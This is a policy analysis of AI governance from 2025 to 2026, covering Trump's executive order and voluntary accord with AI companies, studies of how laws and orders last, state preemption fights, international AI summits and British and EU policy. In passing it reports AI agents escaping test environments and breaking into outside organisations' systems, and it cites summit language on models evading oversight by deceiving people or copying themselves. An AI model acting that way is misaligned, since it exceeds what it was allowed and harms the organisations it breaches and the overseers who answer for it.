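The 2026 accord is weaker on openness. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 promises because companies had published at least some evidence, but a company could do everything it promised in the accord and leave no public trace. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not define the "robust" controls in its first layer precisely enough for an outsider to say that a company has fallen short.

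The promises about marking AI-generated content, bias and privacy have no counterpart in the four layers. This fits the administration's earlier objection to "engineered social agendas" in AI, and the testing body lost its work on labelling content in a similar way. The omission of model weights is more surprising, because the administration says it wants to keep American AI from rivals, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without any controls the company put around it.

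The signatories changed too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the first group to make commitments to each president. Nvidia had joined Biden's commitments in September 2023, and Musk's xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft were in the first group in 2023 but did not sign in 2026.

### Why the administration moved

The hacking ability of new models best explains the June order. Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in computer security, and Axios describes the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences in response. The order's contents fit this account, since officials were to test models for hacking ability, better protect government computer systems, and set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, which had featured prominently in Biden's order. A government worried about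 AI risk in general would probably have included them.

Companies disclosed the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems after the June order, so the incidents cannot explain it. They are a much more plausible explanation for the accord. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the August framework arrived only weeks after agents had breached real companies. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Mascellino connects these incidents directly to the accord's clause on hacking, a clause that would have seemed odd in a safety pledge a year earlier.

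The public was also worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The poll ended nine days before Trump signed the accord, so public concern may have influenced it, but one poll can't show that opinion had shifted. Nothing in the accord slows AI development, even though most respondents thought slowing it would be good.

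The midterm elections of 3 November were five weeks away. Voters' clearest complaint about AI was the local effect of data centres, which were raising worries about electricity demand and bills, and Republicans feared a backlash. Asked about that risk on the day he signed the accord, Trump defended the data centres and said that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". An agreement with famous executives that imposed no immediate burden on anyone was convenient to announce before an election. This is an inference from the timing, and no official says so in any of the reporting.

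Industry lobbying seems to have influenced the form of these measures more than the decision to act. Sacks's part in the June order is well sourced, and he wanted both the 30-day limit and the ban on licensing. The effect of donations is harder to judge. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. A donation of that size certainly helps to get a hearing, but we can't tell from it what the donor asked for. The industry was also divided. Webindia123 reports that the September meeting followed suggestions from technology executives to slow down advanced AI or risk losing control of it. Amodei, the most prominent of them, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

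The causes probably mattered at different times. New hacking abilities put testing on the agenda in the spring, Sacks and the race with China kept it voluntary, and the summer's breaches made it awkward for the White House to have no results by the autumn.

### Turnover without an election

One could argue that none of this was a reversal. Trump opposed AI regulation in January 2025 and still opposed it in September 2026, when he told companies to police themselves. On that reading, the signing ceremony only formalized his existing policy.

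The objection is right about compulsion but overlooks the administration's new interest in what models could do. In January 2025 the administration treated its predecessor's safety measures as an obstacle to American leadership. Seventeen months later the same president ordered his security agencies to measure the capabilities of new models and to seek access to them before release. This was some progress toward early government access to models, but none toward a legal duty to report. A scenario that classed the government only as willing or unwilling would therefore have been wrong about one of these goals.

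The switch must also be able to move more than once between elections. Trump abandoned an order on 21 May and signed a milder one 12 days later. Nobody could have predicted either date from an electoral calendar, and the same people could have produced a different result if the other side had won the argument over the draft.

Planners tend to expect political turnover to destroy their work, so they can easily prepare only for losses. Someone who concluded in early 2025 that Washington would be closed to AI safety until 2029 might have let their contacts and technical proposals lapse. When the opening came, officials had 60 days to design a testing framework. That was too little time to develop the science of measuring a model's abilities from scratch, so they had to rely on existing methods and people.

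The opening could close just as fast. The next president, or Trump himself, could let the accord fade simply by not mentioning it.

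## Do laws outlast executive orders and pledges?

Political scientists have studied how long orders, agencies, programmes and laws last, and their results only partly support the advice to choose statutes over pledges and executive orders. A company can let a pledge lapse without telling anyone, and a president can revoke an order in an afternoon, so people who have watched both happen usually conclude that the next measure should be a statute.

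### What political scientists have measured

Executive orders are more durable than their reputation. About 75% have never been revoked, according to *Executive action that lasts*, an article in the Journal of Public Policy. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate a patient's risk of dying in each year after treatment. She found that an order's lifespan depends on both features fixed at signing and later political changes.

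In 1986 Ronald Reagan issued a single order revoking more than 360 old ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. His White House called the old orders obsolete or inactive. Thrower's main effects weaken when she leaves Reagan's order out.

The 75% figure also counts every order equally, including many that no later president had reason to change, so it is a poor guide to whether an order will survive if the other party has campaigned against it. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Trump's 2025 total of 78 includes memoranda, so the comparison is inexact, but the increase is still large.

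In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. His data include agencies that presidents and departments created without Congress, which is also how the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute.

The standard study of how long programmes last is *After Enactment* (2010) by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. A programme was less likely to last if the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since its creation. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the study's estimate as a 4–5% chance that a programme ends or changes substantially in each of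 its first ten years. At that rate, between 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰) and 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of programmes end or change substantially within ten years.

In *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010), Jordan Ragusa applied survival analysis to the repeal of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. In a later book, he and Nathaniel Birkhead found that repeals are most likely when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority.

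Planners can't use these studies to estimate how many more years a policy would last if it were enacted as a statute. Each study measures a different event, and an agency can close while the law authorizing it stays in force. None of the studies follows the same policy in two legal forms.

### Why some measures last

One explanation is policy feedback. A programme can change the politics around it (Haselswerdt 2014, *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*), most familiarly by creating groups that benefit from it and will defend it.

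In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik follows major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because new airlines entered the market, old ones reorganised, and Congress abolished the board that had set fares, which left few people able or willing to restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but nobody had a strong interest in keeping the tax code simple, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

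Feedback can also work against a law. In 1988, large bipartisan majorities in Congress voted to expand Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Many of the people the expansion was supposed to help were angry about the extra tax that paid for it, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

Almost nobody had a reason to defend Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs. Companies bore the cost, and researchers and journalists could not come to rely on the reports because they were secret. The draft Great American AI Act is more promising in this respect because it would require developers to hire licensed auditors, who would lose business if Congress repealed the law. For the same reason, the auditors might also defend a bad version of it.

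*Persistent unilateral action* uses a formal model to show how feedback can begin with a president's own action instead of a statute. A group too weak to get a law through Congress may benefit from a friendly president's order, grow stronger, and face weaker opposition afterwards. Whether this succeeds depends on how powerful the interest groups involved are. The AI Safety Institute partly fits the model, since testing gave the companies something they valued while Biden was still in office.

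Politicians can also make a measure last by insulating it from their opponents. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politicians who expect to lose power design agencies to be hard for their opponents to control. They write detailed instructions into the law, give commissioners fixed terms, or limit the president's power to dismiss them. In Rui de Figueiredo's 2002 model, which refined Moe's argument, groups that rarely win elections have the most reason to insulate a policy, because they may not get another chance. A group that expects to win again soon may prefer to keep its freedom of action.

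Lewis found in later work that insulated agencies last longer. But the rules that restrain an opponent can also make an agency slow and hard to manage. The protection is also weaker than the law suggests. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a 1914 law allowed a president to remove them only for specified causes such as neglect of duty.

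Legislators often have to make a law easier to undo in order to get it passed. Scheffler (2024) describes such "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law of 2010. The Act is still in force, but Congress and the courts have removed or reduced several of its most important provisions. For instance, a tax on expensive health plans was set to start years later, which made it easier for legislators to accept. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before it took effect.

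### Is it the law or the support behind it?

A bill needs wide support to become law. If statutes last longer than orders, that support may be the reason, rather than their legal form. Presidents also tend to use orders when they can't get a bill through Congress, so orders include more measures that the other party dislikes than statutes do.

Suppose that 50 measures have broad support and 50 have narrow support, and that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for ten years, whatever their legal form. Suppose also that the broadly supported measures consist of 40 laws and ten executive orders, while the narrowly supported ones consist of ten laws and 40 orders.

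Surviving laws: (40 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.4) = 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Surviving orders: (10 × 0.9) + (40 × 0.4) = 25 out of 50, or 50%.

Laws appear to be 30 percentage points more durable, even though legal form made no difference at all.

The federal AI measures of the past few years provide a rough test of whether laws outlast executive orders and pledges, because their legal form did not always correspond to their political support.

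| Measure | Legal form | Support | Under Trump from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Order | Mostly Democratic | Revoked on the first day |
| Reporting of large training runs | Order, using powers from a 1950 statute | Mostly Democratic | Ended with the order |
| AI testing body | Departmental decision | Both parties, companies, security officials | Renamed twice; still tests models |
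| Chip controls on China | Agency rules under a 2018 statute | Both parties | Still in place, with many changes |
| Legal definition of AI | Statute | Both parties | Used in Trump's own AI order |

Broad support predicts a measure's survival better than its legal form does. The clearest example is the testing body, which survived without a statute of its own. Five cases are too few to establish this, though, and it is easy to call a measure's support broad once we know it survived.

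Legal form still has some effect of its own. If Congress had enacted the duties in Order 14110, a determined minority in the Senate could have blocked a bill to repeal them. A president who opposed the law might have declined to enforce it, but courts and a later president could still have applied it.

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, has not had a comparable test. It took effect in January 2026 under the governor who signed it, and his successor takes office in January 2027. If it faced the yearly risk estimated for new federal programmes, it would have had about a 95% chance of surviving its first year anyway. So far, the serious threat to it has come from the federal government.

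### The campaign to override state AI laws

Federal law or action can override state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the ban's failure to opposition among Republicans. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

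Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order directed agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to restrict some of those states' federal funds, including broadband money, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The Justice Department was to set up a task force for the lawsuits, and the Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify laws for the task force to challenge. But an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the president would still need Congress or a court to do that.

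The first case concerned a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. This was apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

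Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). State legislators turned to a compromise bill, SB 26-189, which drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the start date to January 2027. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* describes the bill as a response to the lawsuit and the federal intervention. The federal government thus helped weaken a state law without winning a judgment against it.

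Minnesota's law fared better. It bans AI tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department again supported the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the judge's refusal mainly to the company's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how other state AI laws would fare against free-speech challenges.

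Neither case is a close guide to what will happen to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A law that requires safety frameworks does not raise the equal protection problem alleged in Colorado. A free-speech challenge is more plausible, because a company could object to having to publish anything about its models.

The administration also kept asking Congress to override state AI laws. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in March 2026 that any bill would have to be bipartisan to pass both chambers (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act limited the override to three years. If Congress passed such a bill in early 2027, the override would still last until early 2030, a year into the next president's term.

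By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger federal law that would, in exchange, override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models.

A bargain like this could leave the country with fewer safeguards if the federal government later lost interest. If there were a 50% chance that federal officials would enforce AI safety rules in a given year, and an independent 70% chance that at least one important state would, the chance that somebody would enforce them would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 85%. If the federal law removed the states' rules, the chance would fall to 50%. The bargain would be worthwhile only if the federal rules were much better or their enforcement much more certain.

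Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which will probably change the terms on offer. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

### Two bills blocked in the Senate

In September 2026, two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Both attempts failed, but one senator's objection is enough to block a bill this way, so we can't infer how most senators would have voted.

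John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, went first with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required companies to build an emergency shut-off for superintelligent models. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected on 16 September, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026).

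Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, made his attempt on 29 September, the day Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out the bill's contents:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place.
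- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". He had already proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which combined pre-release testing with voluntary incident reporting, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The newer bill would also have made incident reporting compulsory.

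Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that he shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork of state laws". Cruz was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

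Some Republicans were interested in binding rules. On the same day, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for mandatory tests before release. But Cruz's condition made agreement harder, because it tied a safety law to the dispute over preemption, which had already caused several bills to fail.

Cruz's worry about concentrated power is also relevant to durability. Warner's board would have been in the same department as the existing testing body, which lost much of its freedom to publish in 2026 after an instruction from administration officials. A statute would have given the board firmer authority, but a hostile commerce secretary could still have tried to slow its work.

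### Laws that stay in force but stop working

Even if a law is not repealed, its opponents can still fight over how officials carry it out. *Executive action that lasts* cites earlier work by Patashnik on how such fights can steer a law away from its stated purpose. To make the law fail, opponents may only need to withhold money, staff or enforcement.

TikTok is the clearest recent case of withheld enforcement. In April 2024, Congress passed a law with large majorities from both parties that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended that order until a deal closed a year later. The app stayed available in the United States despite a statute that had broad support and the Supreme Court's approval.

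An agency can also stop working because nobody fills its posts. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers who say they have faced retaliation. It needs at least two members to decide cases, but it had fewer than two from January 2017 to March 2022. The board kept its legal authority and most of its staff, but more than 3,000 appeals piled up under two presidents.

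Congress usually decides agency funding every year, separately from the laws that give agencies their authority. Even if the AI Security and Innovation Act became law, a later Congress could give the federal testing body half the authorised sum, or nothing, without repealing any part of the Act.

A planner assessing an AI governance measure has to consider more than whether it is law. A rule that anyone can enforce in court is harder to neglect than one that only a federal department can enforce. A fixed publication date at least makes neglect visible. Neither helps much if the law depends on specialist testers and the government has let them go.

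### Designing for an unfriendly government

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, argues that AI policy should keep working even when the executive branch is hostile or incompetent. It borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where an aircraft should still be able to land after an engine fails. The essay criticises the Biden administration's reliance on executive orders, voluntary commitments and agency expertise. It recommends spreading authority among courts, Congress and the states, and writing the arrangements into statute.

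Its first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Many existing protections apply only when a worker reports a violation of law, but a dangerous AI model may not break any law. The bill would also protect workers who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public, if they reasonably believe what they report.

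Suppose a company fires an engineer for such a report and she files a complaint with the Labor Department on 1 March. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, by 28 August, she can take the case to a federal district court. Officials can therefore delay her case for six months but cannot block it by failing to act. Congress had already put the same 180-day rule into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for people who report corporate fraud.

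Asterisk concedes that a hostile department could issue a rushed or badly reasoned decision before the deadline. Even then, officials would have taken a position on the record. The engineer also needs a lawyer and enough money to last through a lawsuit, and winning would not by itself force the company to fix the model. The provision is valuable because it protects a source of information when the government is unfriendly, but it does much less than a testing programme would.

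The second example is technical expertise inside Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment gave members nonpartisan analysis of scientific questions from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Asterisk proposes reviving it or building a modern version that could study model capabilities, safety risks and compute thresholds. Legislators would then depend less on lobbyists and the executive branch. The idea has support from both parties, including a recent bill by Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican.

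The office's history also shows a risk in the proposal. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and the new Congress defunded the office the next year but left the statute that created it in place. An office in Congress would be safer from a hostile president than the Commerce Department's testing body, but more exposed to a change of majority.

A more ambitious version would fund a network of technical experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general enforce the law. Asterisk expects this to require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, since Republicans are generally wary of giving regulators more power to sue. The network would also depend on the FTC, and Trump has already shown he will dismiss its commissioners.

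The Asterisk essay acknowledges that spreading authority widely will also make it harder for a future administration with good policies to act quickly, and that some of the states' and Congress's experiments will be unwise or badly designed. It accepts these drawbacks because nobody yet knows which AI risks will matter most or which level of government will handle them best. That reasoning is strongest if AI advances slowly enough for states to learn from each other's mistakes. If a dangerous model appeared with only weeks to respond, a government that wanted to act might have to wait for the courts and legislatures that were supposed to restrain a worse government.

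## How did political change outside the United States affect international AI safety work?

In 2023, planners who worried that Washington might lose interest in AI safety could hope that other governments would continue the work. Safety was the main subject of the first of four AI summits that governments held between November 2023 and February 2026, but the word "safety" does not appear in the final text of the fourth. Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United States all changed leaders over the same period.

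Some governments changed course on AI safety even though their leaders stayed the same, which makes them a useful comparison with governments that changed leaders. If two countries lose interest in a policy at about the same time and only one has a new prime minister, the new prime minister is probably not the main reason. Competition, trade pressure or a changed view of AI would explain the shift better.

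### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They agreed to study the risks together, develop safety tests and meet again in 2024.

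South Korea and Britain ran the second summit in May 2024. They dropped "safety" from the title and made it one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. But the ministers there were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. Their statement, part of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), described models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

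The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs and the environment. Apart from passing mentions, safety is covered in one short paragraph, in which the signatories commend the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they promise to keep working on is to "information integrity", roughly the risk of false or misleading content. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

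A year later, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) dropped safety, calling instead for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". A draft dated 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text, has the same wording on security (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so nobody cut a stronger passage at the last minute.

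| Summit | Host and leader | Title | Signatories | Missing from the US, UK and China | Safety in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain (Sunak) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | None | Main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea (Yoon) and Britain (Sunak) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | China | One of three goals, with dangerous abilities described in detail |
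| Paris, February 2025 | France (Macron) | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US and UK | One short paragraph and passing mentions |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India (Modi) | AI Impact Summit | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | "Secure" and "trustworthy", never "safe" |

The last row gives the number of names on the embassy's list. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

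Both leaders who co-hosted the Seoul summit soon lost office. Sunak called a general election on the summit's second day and lost it in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol that December. But their departures can't explain the change of subject in Paris, because Sunak's government had already announced at Bletchley that France would host the next full summit. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi were leading France and India when those countries backed the Bletchley Declaration, and were still in office when they hosted their own summits.

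The hosts' interests explain more of the AI summits' shift away from safety than elections do. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety. CSIS describes Macron using the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI, and he was also courting investment. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants in India hoped to help countries other than the United States and China shape the technology and share in its benefits. Each host chose the subject that suited it, so a series with a rotating host could lose its original purpose even without an election.

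### Two refusals in Paris

The American refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration is the clearest case of a new government changing international policy. Biden's administration had backed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

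The administration gave no formal reasons for not signing. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that American officials disliked the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. A year later, the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive". The administration had not returned to the Bletchley agenda, but the text had changed enough for it to sign.

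Britain's refusal is harder to explain. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had defeated Sunak, told reporters that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The spokesman denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. If we believe him, the two countries refused for opposite reasons. Law Gazette also interpreted the text as too weak for Britain and too interventionist for Washington.

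The official explanation for Britain's earlier refusal is open to doubt, because in February 2026 Starmer's government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and has very little on national security. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times. Commentators at the time of the refusal suspected that Starmer wanted to stay close to the new administration and avoid tariffs, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. Two decisions cannot prove a motive, and British officials may have thought the New Delhi text harmless. But trade and alliance politics fit both decisions, and the official explanation fits only the refusal.

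China's record is a reason not to read too much into signatures. China backed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but signed neither Seoul statement, even though Xi Jinping was in power throughout.

### Britain: three prime ministers and no AI bill

In the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which lists the laws a British government intends to pass, the promise became an intention to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026) quotes both in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, and notes that the May 2026 speech had no AI bill.

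Starmer did not legislate on AI, and his government told its AI institute not to work on bias. Experts in GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, written soon after the election, had predicted that he would legislate, and that he would care less than Sunak about existential risk and more about nearer harms such as bias and threats to workers' rights.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same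 day.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which was largely true of its research on advanced models. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain the new name. In the letter Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves". He had also told the institute to test models regardless of where they came from or whether they were openly released. Britain renamed its institute but kept more of its earlier work than the United States did. The American institute's new mandate, four months later, left risks from the models themselves out of its examples.

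The bill fared worse. By January 2026 it was no longer clear when the government might publish one, "if at all" (Hersey 2026). The party that had promised the law was still in power, with a majority large enough to pass it, so an election loss does not explain the delay. Two plausible causes are the government's fear of annoying Washington and its hope that AI would help to deliver economic growth. Both would have discouraged a bill, so people outside the government cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

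Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a general election. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the background as strained public services, the cost of living and low trust in politicians, so AI probably had little to do with the change of leader. The government's position on AI legislation also changed little at first. That month, a minister in the House of Lords answered a question about AI laws by pointing to a planned bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the government declined to support a bill from the backbench MP Alex Sobel that would have banned the development of superintelligent AI, although it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

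Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then suggested that Britain did not need such a law because it had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but that is not a ban on training. The argument also doesn't cover models trained elsewhere. When Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

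### The Manchester Compact

Burnham was more ambitious abroad. In September 2026 he proposed to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays the original report by Politico). On 30 November he gave a committee of MPs the details of what he called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

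- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three are close to the agenda of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so safety was again central to British diplomacy within a year of the New Delhi summit. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. A recent budget had provided £500 million for several purposes, including testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences.

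He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to act sooner. A British AI bill would follow the international principles, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bill has no timetable. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights had called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

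Delaying the law until a compact is agreed is risky, because Britain will have neither if the talks fail. The G20 normally works by consensus, so one unwilling government can weaken or block a text. The members did adopt a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the meeting, but a safety compact would be worth much less without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

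Burnham's proposal may not have depended on the change of prime minister. He attributed it to the technology, telling the MPs that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Leaders have obvious reasons to give that kind of explanation, but there is some independent support for it. Breese describes growing pressure on the government after reports that AI agents had attacked public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. The United States had no new leader, but Trump also became more interested in safety that summer and signed his accord with AI companies in the same month, a week after Burnham's first proposal became public. Burnham may have chosen the G20 and the form of the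 compact, but Starmer would have faced the same incidents and might well have done something similar.

### The European Union: new politics, old timetable

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, just after elections in which parties on the right gained seats in the European Parliament. A new European Commission, the EU's executive, took office that December. Its president was still Ursula von der Leyen, whose first Commission had proposed the Act in 2021.

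On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) observed that day that Europe seemed to be having second thoughts about strict rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act itself. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, had been due to apply from August 2026. The proposal could delay them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliamentary committees had agreed their position on this "omnibus" by April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

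The elections probably made simplification easier to pass, but von der Leyen led the Commission both when it wrote the rules and when it sought to postpone them, so she, at least, changed her mind. The most visible reason is competition. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report she had commissioned, which warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and blamed regulation for part of the gap. Trump added trade pressure in August 2025, when he threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But European companies were also asking for a pause, so the Commission would have had reason to delay the rules without American pressure.

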